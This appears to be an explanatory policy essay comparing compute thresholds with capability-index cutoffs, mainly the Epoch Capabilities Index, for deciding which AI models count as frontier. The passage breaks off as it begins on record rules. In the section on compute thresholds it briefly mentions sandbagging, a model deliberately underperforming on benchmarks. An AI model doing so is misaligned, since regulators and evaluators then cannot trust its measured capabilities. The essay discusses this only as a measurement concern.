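# Capability-index thresholds for defining frontier AI models

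## Why anyone needs to say which models are frontier

In AI policy, a frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The term appears in statutes, audit proposals and research papers, but has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists four competing definitions: capability relative to today's best models, capability together with the potential for severe harm, the amount of computation used in training, and a mixture of capability, size and computation. The choice of definition determines which models count as frontier.

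Another option is a capability index, which combines each model's results on many tests into a single score. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes one, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Under the simplest rule, a model would count as frontier if its score reached a stated cutoff.

A general-purpose model, such as the kind behind ChatGPT, can write, translate, program and answer questions, whereas older AI systems did a single job. American laws tend to call it a foundation model. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* defines one as a model that is trained on a broad data set, designed for general output and adaptable to many distinct tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare models. MMLU, for example, tests general knowledge.

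Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One Nvidia A100, a chip widely used for AI, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at its rated speed (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024). A training run of 10^25 operations would therefore keep about 53,000 of these chips busy for a week.

### What a frontier set is for

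The most consequential reason to define frontier models is to decide which developers have extra legal duties. Under the EU's AI Act, a developer whose general-purpose model took more than 10^25 FLOP to train must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate "systemic" risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. If the model is just under that threshold, the developer has only the lighter duties that apply to every general-purpose model, unless the Commission designates the model individually.

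Auditing rules also have to define which models are frontier. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 requiring large developers of frontier models to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, the first such requirement in any American state. The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose audits for general-purpose systems whose performance on a broad suite of benchmarks is no more than a year behind the state of the art. The two definitions can cover different models. An efficient new model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations could score near the top of the benchmarks but fall outside the Illinois definition, while an older model above 10^26 operations stays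 inside it long after better ones have appeared.

Researchers who report what "frontier models" do have to choose which models to count, and they often choose informally. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, names seven: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Muse Spark, Grok 4.3, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. He describes them as the state of the art but gives no test for whether a model belongs on the list. This does little harm in an introductory memo. But adding or removing one weak model can change the result of a study that reports an average failure rate across frontier models, or the gap between American and Chinese developers.

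### Why the first laws counted computation

The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP. American policymakers chose 10^26, first in a 2023 executive order (since revoked) and then in the statutes of California, New York and Illinois. Heim and Koessler estimated that these amounts would cost roughly $7 million and $70 million in rented chip time, counting only the final large training run. The biggest training runs were growing about fourfold a year when they wrote, so the tenfold difference between the two thresholds corresponds to about twenty months of growth.

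The argument for compute begins with scaling laws, the empirical finding that a model's prediction error (its "loss") falls in a regular way as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with better performance on practical tasks. A more capable model can also do more damage, either because somebody misuses it or because more people rely on it when it fails. Three steps therefore connect compute to risk. Heim and Koessler concede that the relationship at every step is imprecise, and they call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

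Supporters of compute thresholds defend them on practical grounds. A developer can calculate a training run's compute in advance from the model's design and the quantity of data, and will do so anyway because so much money is at stake. Regulators can therefore impose duties early, such as protecting the model against theft during training. The owner of a data centre can confirm how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's code or data. Because compute costs money, a high threshold also spares start-ups and university groups. A developer who cuts compute to stay below the threshold will end up with a worse model if it uses the same methods.

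Benchmark results did badly on most of these criteria. Nobody can test a model before it exists. Researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, small changes in a question's wording can shift a score, and a developer could make a model underperform on purpose (known as sandbagging). Heim and Koessler concluded that compute should serve as an initial filter to identify models that deserve a closer look, with evaluations of each model then informing the choice of safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from an industry body, takes the same view but is if anything more cautious, describing compute as "at best" such a filter.

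Compute is not always easy to measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) points out that companies do not necessarily disclose, or even track, the exact figure, so outsiders may have to estimate it.

### How compute and capability come apart

Training methods improve every year, so a given level of performance takes fewer operations than it used to. A model just under a fixed compute threshold today can therefore do more than a model just over it could a few years ago. Better data has a similar effect. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) cites research in which developers got a better model with no extra compute by removing duplicates and weak material from the training data. Cohere, which develops models and has an interest in the outcome, also lists small models that beat large ones, such as Llama-3 8B against Falcon 180B. The numbers in those names are billions of parameters,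 the adjustable values inside a model. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a small model trained on far more data can use as much compute as a large one.

Rising training efficiency creates a dilemma for regulators who use compute thresholds, as Heim and Koessler recognise. A given capability takes less compute to reach, so the regulator has to lower the threshold to keep it at the same level of capability. But cheaper and more efficient training also lets more small developers reach any given threshold, which is a reason to raise it.

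Distillation also breaks the link between training compute and capability. A developer trains a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, and the small model picks up much of the stronger one's ability. Most of the computation behind that ability was used to train the stronger model, which another developer may have done. The Illinois text adds together the compute of the original run and any later fine-tuning (further training on narrower data), but does not mention the compute of the stronger model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that distillation and the reuse of existing models could keep comparably capable models below the legal thresholds.

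A model also uses computation when it answers, usually called inference compute. It can write out a long chain of reasoning before it replies, or produce many candidate answers and keep the best. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing threshold regimes and finds none that attaches a duty to inference. In its hypothetical example, an ability that takes 10^26 training operations when the model answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 when the model samples repeatedly or reasons at length. Because 10^24 is below both legal thresholds, even a much smaller saving would matter.

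One fix is to count both training and inference compute. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* suggests a weighted sum of their logarithms. Multiplying either amount by ten then adds a fixed number of points, and the weights express how far one can substitute for the other. But inference compute depends partly on a setting, since the same model can answer with little or much of it, so a regulator would have to decide which setting counts.

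Heim and Koessler anticipated part of this problem. They cite estimates that fine-tuning and other enhancements after the main training run can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1 percent to the cost. They argued that such gains were unlikely to let a model overtake rivals trained with orders of magnitude more compute, and that any weakening of the link between training compute and capability would be gradual. Their argument was reasonable in 2024 but has held up poorly. By January 2026, Brundage and colleagues were citing the compute of the main training run as an example of a proxy that can fail, because reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and inference compute had both grown in relative importance. If developers spend very different shares of their budgets on these, a ranking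 by training compute may not match a ranking by capability.

A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier, though a regulator may still have good reasons to supervise them. In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model available in the EU that its developer had officially reported as above 10^25, and a few others that outside estimates put above it. Sexton, drawing on Epoch AI, gives at least 30 by June 2025 and a projection of 357 by 2030. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it.

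A compute threshold could also move. Heim and Koessler mention one that stays an order of magnitude below the largest training run to date. That would deal with the crowding but not with distillation or inference, since it would still rank models by their training compute.

### Frontier status and danger

Much of the debate runs together two properties that a model can have separately. To call a model frontier is to give its position relative to other models, and the position changes whenever somebody releases a better one. A danger threshold is a level of a specific hazardous ability, and a model reaches it or fails to reach it regardless of what its competitors can do. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. (The industry's own term is "capability threshold", which is easy to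 confuse with a cutoff on general capability.)

OpenAI's safety framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), defines two capability levels without referring to the state of the art. A model reaches "High" in a field such as cyberattack when its abilities significantly increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" when they open a new kind of route with no ready precedent.

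A frontier model can be harmless, because some model will always be the most capable, even in years when no model is very capable. In 2024, some developers reported finding no dangerous capabilities in models that were then at the frontier.

The opposite case, a dangerous model that does not count as frontier, is more worrying. A model that can help an amateur build a weapon keeps that ability after better models overtake it. Under the one-year rule of Brundage and colleagues, it would eventually leave the frontier set while remaining just as dangerous, perhaps with many more copies in circulation. The findings of a separate bill before the Illinois General Assembly state that models behind the frontier may in future pose significant catastrophic risk. A specialised model, such as one trained on biological data, might also score poorly on general benchmarks and still be dangerous in its own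 field. Brundage and colleagues accept that their definition leaves such models out, and suggest adding separate triggers for particular risks.

When the concern is danger, the best reason to single out frontier models is that developers and regulators know least about the newest and most capable systems, and new hazardous abilities will probably appear in them first. That justifies examining frontier models first and most closely. It does not justify treating a model as safe because it has fallen behind the frontier, or determine which safeguards a model needs once an evaluator has found a hazardous ability. Those decisions require danger thresholds, which also need occasional revision because the same ability does less harm in a society that has prepared for it.

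To identify frontier models, several authors already use capability instead of computation. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by what models can do, expressly sets no fixed threshold for parameters or training compute, and predicts that the boundary will move with the technology. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would set obligations according to what a system can do. Capability is closer to what people worry about than a count of operations, but a developer cannot look it up. The one-year rule is closer to a usable test, but somebody still has to choose the benchmarks and decide how to combine them when one model leads in mathematics and another in programming. The people who build a capability index make those choices, and the index gives each model a score.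 If capability is what matters, the question is whether a legislator, an auditor or a researcher can use that score to define the frontier.

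## How a capability index turns benchmark results into one score

Most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method behind the ECI, uses 1,324 results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. With a plain average, a model tested mostly on easy benchmarks would rank above a better model tested mostly on hard ones. Using a single benchmark does not work for long either. Epoch AI estimates that a typical benchmark is useful for one to three years, after which the best models all score too close to the maximum to tell apart.

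The ECI uses item response theory, a technique examiners developed to compare students who had sat different exams. If enough students sat both exams A and B, their results show how much harder B is, and an examiner can then compare a student who sat only A with one who sat only B. Epoch treats models as the students and benchmarks as the exams. Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index. Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the ranking, paid for the Rosetta Stone paper, and two of its researchers co-wrote it. However, Epoch owns the index and publishes the code, so outsiders can rerun the calculation.

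### Preparing the results

Epoch runs some of the benchmarks itself, under consistent conditions, and takes other results from independent leaderboards and, mainly for older benchmarks, from developers' own reports. Epoch AI's *FAQ* acknowledges that developers may publish only their best results, and says that the in-house tests and the leaderboards partly address this. Developers can also train their models towards particular benchmarks. Ho and colleagues looked for signs of this by estimating capability twice, once from benchmarks whose results the big developers publicise and once from benchmarks whose results they do not. Models scored the equivalent of about 3 ECI points higher on the publicised set, but random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large. The test used only 19 benchmarks, so it cannot rule out a real effect of that size, which could be enough to put a model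 above a cutoff.

Raw scores need a correction for guessing. A model that picks answers at random on a four-option multiple-choice test will get about 25 percent, so a raw score of 25 percent shows no ability at all. The usual correction subtracts the chance score and divides by the room left above it:

corrected score = (raw score − chance score) / (1 − chance score)

A raw score of 25 percent becomes 0, and a raw score of 62.5 percent becomes 50 percent. Some benchmarks also have a ceiling below 100 percent because a few answers in their answer keys are wrong.

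The same model can have several results on one benchmark, since testers may let it reason briefly or at length. Ho and colleagues kept the highest result. In an early edition of the ECI, which listed the settings separately, Epoch AI gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a score of 138.1 with no reasoning budget and 142.5 with a budget of 32,000 tokens (fragments of words). Taking the best result avoids having to choose how much inference compute to allow, because the score describes the model at the strongest setting anyone has tried. It also favours models that testers have tried in many settings, since the highest of several noisy results tends to be a lucky one.

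Finally, Epoch leaves out models with too little evidence. The FAQ sets a minimum of four benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets a stricter minimum of four corrected scores between 0.1 and 0.9, although a model that qualifies keeps its other scores too. When Ho and colleagues relaxed their own minimum, more models got implausibly high or low estimates. Because of these requirements, a new model may have no ECI score for a while after its release. The stricter rule is a particular problem for very strong models, which can score above 0.9 on most available benchmarks.

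### The formula

Epoch assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty:

expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, the number that Epoch publishes as the ECI. D is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale as C. The slope, α, controls how quickly scores on that benchmark rise as capability increases. σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), an S-shaped curve that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. When C equals D, the input to σ is zero, and the model should score 50 percent because σ(0) is one half.

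Take a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1:

| Model's capability (C) | C − D | α × (C − D) | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 | −20 | −2 | 12% |
| 140 | −10 | −1 | 27% |
| 150 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 160 | 10 | 1 | 73% |
| 170 | 20 | 2 | 88% |

On this benchmark, 10 extra points of capability raise the score by 23 percentage points in the middle of the table but only 15 at the bottom. Each 10-point increase still multiplies the odds, meaning the score divided by its shortfall from 100 percent, by the same factor of e, or about 2.7.

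When a benchmark's slope is steeper, scores rise by the same amount over a narrower range of ECI. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, with ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. Both have a difficulty of 145.4. A model needs about 35 ECI points to go from 20 to 80 percent on WeirdML and only about 13 on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models close to 145, but WeirdML is still informative about models far above or below it.

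### Fitting every model and benchmark together

If the difficulties and slopes were known, the formula would give a model's capability from its score. A model that scores 73 percent on the benchmark in the table would have a capability of about 160. Suppose the same model scores 60 percent on a second benchmark, with a difficulty of 155 and a slope of 0.2. That score implies a capability of about 157. The best estimate lies between the two. If the benchmarks are equally noisy, it is closer to 157, because a one-point change in capability changes the expected score more on the steeper second benchmark.

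But nobody knows the difficulties and slopes in advance, so they have to be estimated at the same time as the capabilities. Ho and colleagues used least squares, adjusting all three sets of values to make the squared differences between predicted and actual scores as small as possible, with a mild penalty against extreme values. Epoch has since moved to a Bayesian method, which produces a range of plausible values for each quantity instead of a single best one. The published ECI is the average of a model's range, and Epoch gives a 90 percent interval alongside it. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not the release date, developer or training compute, so an efficiently trained or distilled model gets whatever score its results support.

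The fit alone does not determine the scale. Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty keeps the gaps between them, and therefore the predictions, the same. Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On that scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a capability of 1.81 and GPT-5 had 2.65. For the ECI, Epoch shifts and stretches the results so that those two models score 130 and 150. The 0.84 units between them become 20 points, so one original unit equals about 24 points. OpenAI's o3 had 2.51, which converts to 130 + 20 × (2.51 − 1.81) / 0.84, or about 146.7. At the start of September 2026, after most of a year of further data, Epoch AI had o3 at 147.1.

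Using a single score assumes that one number can describe what a model can do. Ho and colleagues say that it cannot do so fully, but defend it as the simplest approach to try. It works fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, predicted scores accounted for an average of 81 percent of the variation in actual scores. The errors follow a pattern, though. Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. On GeoBench, which uses images, several Claude models did worse than predicted, while Gemini models did better. A highly specialised model can also get a low ECI despite being excellent in its own field. Epoch AI now publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cyber tasks, and other researchers have tried versions of the ECI with several dimensions.

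### What the numbers mean

An ECI of 155 has meaning only in comparison with other models' scores or alongside the benchmark results that go with it. The scale has no maximum and no human reference score, and zero does not correspond to a model with no ability. In the early edition that listed settings separately, GPT-4 scored 125.7. It correctly answered 92 percent of the questions on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1 percent on a mock version of AIME, an American mathematics competition. GPT-5, with an ECI of 150, scored 87 percent on the mock AIME and 25 percent on FrontierMath, a much harder benchmark.

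A model that scores 10 points above another should do better on nearly any benchmark that is neither too easy nor too hard for both of them, and the formula gives the expected margin. Score differences also track at least one outside measure, the "time horizon". The research organisation METR estimates this as the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. Ho and colleagues found a close relationship between their capability scores and the logarithm of the time horizon. When the ECI launched, a 5-point increase corresponded roughly to a doubling of the time horizon.

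Ratios and percentage differences between scores are not meaningful, because they depend on Epoch's arbitrary choice of zero. GPT-5 scores 15 percent higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the ECI scale (150 against 130) but 46 percent higher on the WinoGrande scale (2.65 against 1.81).

The choice of scale affects any cutoff set as a percentage of the top score. Suppose a regulator defined frontier models as those with at least 95 percent of the highest score. The leader at the start of September 2026 was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 162.5, so the cutoff would be 154.4, about 8 points lower. Had Epoch fixed its two reference models at 30 and 50 instead of 130 and 150, the leader would have scored 62.5 and the cutoff would have been only about 3 points lower. Many models would have lost their frontier status because of a choice Epoch made for readability. A cutoff set 8 points below the leader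 would include the same models on either scale, provided that the size of a point stays the same.

### Whether a point is always worth the same

Epoch describes the ECI scale as linear. It writes in its FAQ that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but that other things people care about may not increase in proportion to the ECI.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* disputes the claim of equal steps. The essay, written with support from the research group Forethought, argues that the equal intervals come from the logistic curve and not from the models. Under that curve, three models that score 50, 73 and 96 percent on the benchmark in the table would have capabilities of 150, 160 and about 182, so the second gap is more than twice the first. If Epoch had assumed a straight line that stops at 0 and 100 percent, the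 two gaps would be equal, because each is 23 percentage points. The data hardly favour either assumption. When Ho and colleagues tried such a line, it accounted for 86.8 percent of the variation in scores, against 86.4 percent for the logistic curve.

The essay treats this as a fairly minor problem. A different curve would change some of the small gaps, such as the one between two successive Gemini models, but the overall pattern would be much the same. Models' ECI scores have a correlation of about 0.97 with their plain rank order. The choice of curve is therefore probably acceptable for studying a decade of progress. A cutoff a few points below the leader is more sensitive to that choice, because its effect depends on those small gaps.

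A more serious problem is that the index assumes every benchmark follows a curve of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and slope. If each benchmark could have its own shape, the results would still rank the models but would no longer determine the distances between them. The benchmarks are also not neutral, because their designers target what current models can nearly do. Since 2024, many benchmarks have concentrated on mathematics, programming and multi-step problems, the strengths of the newer "reasoning" models. According to the essay, benchmarks released since the start of 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones.

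In one of the index's best-known findings, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the top ECI score began to rise about 90 percent faster in April 2024. The models may really have improved faster, or the index may have shifted towards the kind of task at which they were improving most. The essay calls its evidence for the second explanation far from conclusive.

A result in the Rosetta Stone paper gives some support to the objection. On a version of the scale that went further back in time, GPT-3 scored 1.01, GPT-4 scored 1.62 and GPT-5 scored 2.61. The second jump is about 60% larger than the first, yet many people who used the models found it less impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest that intermediate releases made the later jump less noticeable, and that thin data made the older scores unreliable. Either explanation could be right. But if "impressive" means impressive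 to people, equal steps on the scale do not match equal steps in these users' judgement.

The critics are right that there is no independent reason to treat the scale's intervals as equal. This matters less for defining a frontier, because changing the curve mostly preserves the order of the models, and models far behind the leader stay far behind. A gap of 4 points is best read as a modest difference in benchmark performance under Epoch's assumptions, and it need not represent the same difference in ability at 110 as at 160.

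### Why scores move when models do not

Because Epoch estimates all model scores and benchmark difficulties together, a new result for one model can change the scores of others. New benchmarks often cause such changes. At first few models do well on a hard benchmark, so nearly all its results lie on the flat bottom of the curve, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the estimated difficulty is too high at this stage. When stronger models score in the middle range, the estimate falls, and every earlier model that took the benchmark gets less credit for its result.

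A model's score can also change because Epoch fixes the scores of the two reference models. If a new benchmark result lowers the estimate of GPT-5's capability, GPT-5 stays at 150 and the other models above Claude 3.5 Sonnet go up instead.

Two editions of Epoch's own data show how large the changes can be. The first covers models released up to December 2025 and the second is from the start of September 2026:

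| Model | Epoch AI, earlier edition | Epoch AI, September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 153.99 | 153.06 | −0.93 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.03 | 153.31 | +1.28 |
| o3-pro | 148.75 | 147.51 | −1.24 |
| Qwen3-Max | 145.27 | 143.82 | −1.45 |
| o4-mini | 144.92 | 146.40 | +1.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 140.45 | 142.99 | +2.54 |

Gemini 3 Pro was ahead of GPT-5.2 in the earlier edition and is slightly behind it in the later one. Between the two editions, three models (o4-mini, GPT-5 mini and DeepSeek-V3.2) would have risen above a cutoff of 145 and two, both from Alibaba's Qwen family, would have fallen below it, without any developer releasing anything. Epoch does not say how much of the change came from new results and how much from revisions to the data or the method. Either cause would create the same problem for someone using a fixed cutoff. Epoch also warns in its FAQ that it may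 one day revisit the two reference points, which would change every score at once.

### Why some scores are less certain than others

The width of the interval around a score varies greatly between models. At the start of September 2026, the 90 percent interval was 2.3 points wide for GPT-5.1, which scores 149.6, and 6.4 points wide for Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model. Old, weak models had the widest intervals. The interval for LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in 2023, covered almost 18 points. GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet have no interval because Epoch fixes their scores by definition.

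The shape of the curve explains much of this pattern. Epoch's method assumes that benchmark results have some random noise, which is largest for scores near 50 percent and smaller towards 0 and 100. If the earlier benchmark with a slope of 0.1 has noise of 10 percentage points at its midpoint, a score of 50 percent has an uncertainty of about 4 ECI points. At 90 percent the noise falls to 6 percentage points, but the curve is so much flatter there that the uncertainty rises to nearly 7 ECI points. At 99 percent, noise of only 2 percentage points corresponds to about 20 ECI points, so a nearly perfect score shows that a model is good but gives very little information about how good.

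A new leading model scores close to the maximum on many existing benchmarks, so only the few that are hard enough help determine its index score. Weak models score near zero on almost all recent benchmarks, so those benchmarks help little in placing them. The scale is set by the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, which probably adds to the uncertainty at both ends, because any error in that gap grows in proportion to a model's distance from those two.

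Uncertainty about the top model's score can shrink as testers add harder benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's interval was 6.8 points wide in the earlier edition, when it was the highest-scoring model, and 3.8 points wide in the later one. Intervals for many older models also narrowed, so harder benchmarks cannot be the whole explanation. But a definition of the frontier has to be applied when a model is new, which is when its score is least certain relative to its close rivals. The chance that the model is really on the other side of the cutoff matters more at that point.

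### Indices with other ingredients

The company Artificial Analysis publishes a rival to the ECI, the Intelligence Index, which combines each model's results on a chosen list of tests into one number without first estimating how hard each test is. Its method is easier to explain than the ECI's, and a new result for one model doesn't change the other models' scores. But the score depends directly on which tests are on the list. For example, if an index averaged ten tests and its publisher replaced two on which a model scored 90 percent with two on which it scored 50 percent, the model's average would drop by 8 points.

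GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, scored 61 on version 4.1.1 of the Intelligence Index but 53 on version 4.3. A law that set the cutoff at 55 without naming a version would have covered Astra under version 4.1.1 but not under version 4.3.

The ECI handles new tests better because it accounts for each benchmark's difficulty. A model with an ECI of 150 should score 27 percent on a benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1, so that result would not change its estimate. Epoch doesn't set the benchmarks' weights by hand, but the choice of benchmarks still matters. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight, even though the questions and answers would be the same.

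The name "ECI" refers to more than one scale. Anthropic has adapted Epoch's code for internal use, and a third-party reference page, *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, traces the internal version to the company's evaluations of its model Claude Mythos Preview. The companion page, *Epoch AI*, describes a data set of about 300 models, mostly from Epoch's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly Anthropic's own. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so the two sets of scores are not directly comparable. An internal ECI of 155 would not show whether a model had reached a cutoff of 155 on the public index.

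## Rules that turn a score into a set of models

Using an index score to decide which models are frontier requires a rule. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a simple decision rule that compares a quantity with a value, such as training compute with 10^26 FLOP, and gives more scrutiny to whatever exceeds the value. With an index, the quantity is the model's score, and the rules differ mainly in how they set the value. It can be a constant or depend on today's best model, last year's best model or a ranking.

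In the formulas, C is a model's index score and L(t) is the leader's score, the highest of any model released by date t. The historical examples use Epoch AI's data of 1 September 2026, which does not yet include the two latest records. The leader's score was 165 on 1 September, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra raised it to 167 on 3 September.

### Fixed lines and distances from the leader

Under a fixed-line rule, a model is frontier if

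C ≥ k

where k never moves. A stronger model changes nothing for the others, so a developer who knows its model's score knows its status, unless Epoch later revises the score. The set can only grow. Suppose a legislator had drawn the line at 150 in August 2025, when GPT-5 was the only model to reach it. Inkling-Small, from the company Thinking Machines, would have entered the set in July 2026 with a score of 150.2, more than 12 points behind the leader at the time. A line well above the current leader has the opposite problem. At 160, the rule would have covered no model until GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 in April 2026. A fixed line marks a level of capability, and that level coincides with the frontier only around the time when the leader passes it.

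A distance rule ties the cutoff to the leader:

C ≥ L(t) − d

When a new model beats the top score, the cutoff rises by the same margin. The set always has at least one member, and older models drop out without anyone amending the rule. The weakness is that the cutoff depends on a single score, which usually belongs to a new model and is therefore quite uncertain.

One exceptional release can also remove every other model from the set. With d = 5, OpenAI's o1 would have done this on 17 December 2024. It scored 142.7, six points above the previous record, so the cutoff would have risen to 137.7, higher than any other model's score. o1 would have been the only frontier model for 34 days, until the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 with a score of 139.7. Someone reading the list in early January could have concluded that OpenAI had no serious competition, even though DeepSeek was about to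 release a model that scored only three points lower.

### Converting points into months

Most people would find it easier to choose d if it were a length of time. According to Epoch AI, the top ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. On that basis,

months = 12 × points / 14

so 5 points are worth about 4.3 months, 14 points are worth a year, and a single point is worth 26 days.

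The conversion assumes that progress keeps following the same straight line. For non-reasoning models, which Epoch AI tracks from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, the slope was 6 points a year. At that rate, 5 points corresponded to 10 months. A 5-point rule written in 2023 and left unchanged would have become more than twice as strict, measured in time. Epoch fitted the current line to records up to June 2026, so later values are extrapolations. The line gives 165.3 for 3 September, with a 90 percent prediction interval from 162.0 to 170.8. GPT-6 Astra is inside that interval and about a month and a half ahead of the line.

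The top score rises in jumps, which the formula smooths out. Between August and November 2025, GPT-5 Pro added only 0.3 points to GPT-5's 150, and then Gemini 3 Pro added almost 3 points in a day. On 3 September 2026, a score of 162 was 5 points behind the leader, or 4.3 months by the formula, but Claude Fable 5 had first taken the top score past 162 on 9 June, less than three months earlier. A score of 153 was a year behind by the formula, although Gemini 3 Pro had passed that level only nine and a half months before.

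The conversion also can't be used to predict how fast a particular developer will catch up. A model that is 4.3 months behind can do roughly what the best models could do 4.3 months ago, but its developer might need two months or a year to gain the next 5 points.

A legislator who trusts the trend could let the cutoff rise on a published timetable, say by 14 points a year from a stated starting value:

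C ≥ k + 14 × (years since the start)

No competitor's release would move this cutoff, and developers could plan for it. But if progress stalled, the cutoff would rise above the leading model's score and leave the set empty. If it sped up, the set would fill with models far behind the leader.

### Two published time-lag rules

Some definitions state the gap directly as a length of time. In *Our mission*, the Frontier Model Forum defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms "all other models that have been widely deployed for at least 12 months". The auditing definition from Brundage and colleagues covers systems as well as models and sets the limit at "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art".

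To apply the Forum's definition with an index, take every model that has been in wide use for a year or more and find the highest score among them. A newer model is frontier if it beats that score:

C > L(t − 12 months)

The auditing definition gives nearly the same test. A model is no more than a year behind if it at least matches the best model of a year ago, so the test uses ≥ instead of >. On 3 September 2026, the best model that had been out for a year was GPT-5, so the cutoff under both definitions was its score of 150.

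The definitions mostly agree about GPT-5 itself despite the two signs, because the Forum's wording requires a model to outperform all *other* models that have been out for a year. GPT-5 still did so on 3 September. Read literally, the definition keeps GPT-5 in the set until 7 October 2026, when GPT-5 Pro, which scores 0.3 points higher, will have been out for a year.

Brundage and colleagues consider the two definitions similar and say the main difference is that one includes systems. A system is a model plus the software around it, such as tools for searching the web or running code. A company can make a product considerably more capable by improving that software, and an index that scores only models would not reflect the change.

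Under the Forum's definition, a model can also qualify by outperforming older models on "high-risk capability assessments" instead of ordinary benchmarks, so a specialised model with a mediocre ECI could still count. The auditing definition refers only to general capability benchmarks. The Forum measures a model's age from when it is widely deployed, so a model that its developer keeps in-house never raises the cutoff, however capable it is.

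The definitions also have different purposes. The Frontier Model Forum uses its definition to decide which companies may join, and made it wider than the current state of the art so that more of them could contribute. That is a sensible way to recruit members, but it gives a regulator no particular reason to choose twelve months. Brundage and colleagues give the year only as an example of a fixed lag in their diagram. They recommend a basic level of audit for frontier AI generally and a more demanding one for the companies closest to the state of the art. They don't define "closest" numerically, but a distance rule could.

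#### What happens when a stronger model appears

A time-lag rule sets the cutoff at the top score from twelve months earlier, so a new leader does not affect it for a year. The rule is unusually predictable because the cutoffs for the coming year are already known. If Epoch does not revise the scores and the models concerned count as widely deployed, the cutoff will rise from 150 to 150.3 in October 2026, 153.1 in November and 155.1 in December. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026 with a score of 161.6, would qualify as a frontier model until April 2027, when GPT-5.5 Pro's score would become the cutoff.

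Brundage and colleagues concede that very few systems would be in scope if general capability scores stopped rising quickly, and that more would be if the rise sped up. Something close to such a slowdown happened in March 2024, a year after GPT-4's release. On today's scores, Claude 3 Opus was the only newer model to beat GPT-4, by 0.3 points. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 0.2 points below GPT-4, would have been outside the set. A 5-point distance rule would have put the cutoff at 121.5 and comfortably included GPT-4 Turbo.

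So the two rules respond to a slowdown in opposite ways. If nobody beats GPT-6 Astra before September 2027, the time-lag cutoff will climb to 167 and leave Astra as almost the only model in the set, while a 5-point distance cutoff will stay at 162 and admit every competitor that reaches it. Which rule is better depends on what the set is for. The distance rule suits auditing, because a crowded field near the top is a reason to audit more developers. A researcher who wants to know what is new at the frontier would be better served by the time-lag rule, since its nearly empty set would reflect how little there is to study.

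"A year behind" can also be calculated in three ways, which give different cutoffs. Comparing models with the actual record of a year earlier gives a cutoff of 150, and comparing them with Epoch's trend line on the same date gives about 151. Subtracting 14 points from the current leader's score gives 153, which is higher than 150 because the record rose by 17 points over the year, not 14. Claude Sonnet 4.6, at 152.2, is frontier under the first two calculations but not the third. A rule that uses a time lag has to specify which calculation to use.

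### Record rules

A record rule looks at the moment of release. A model is frontier if

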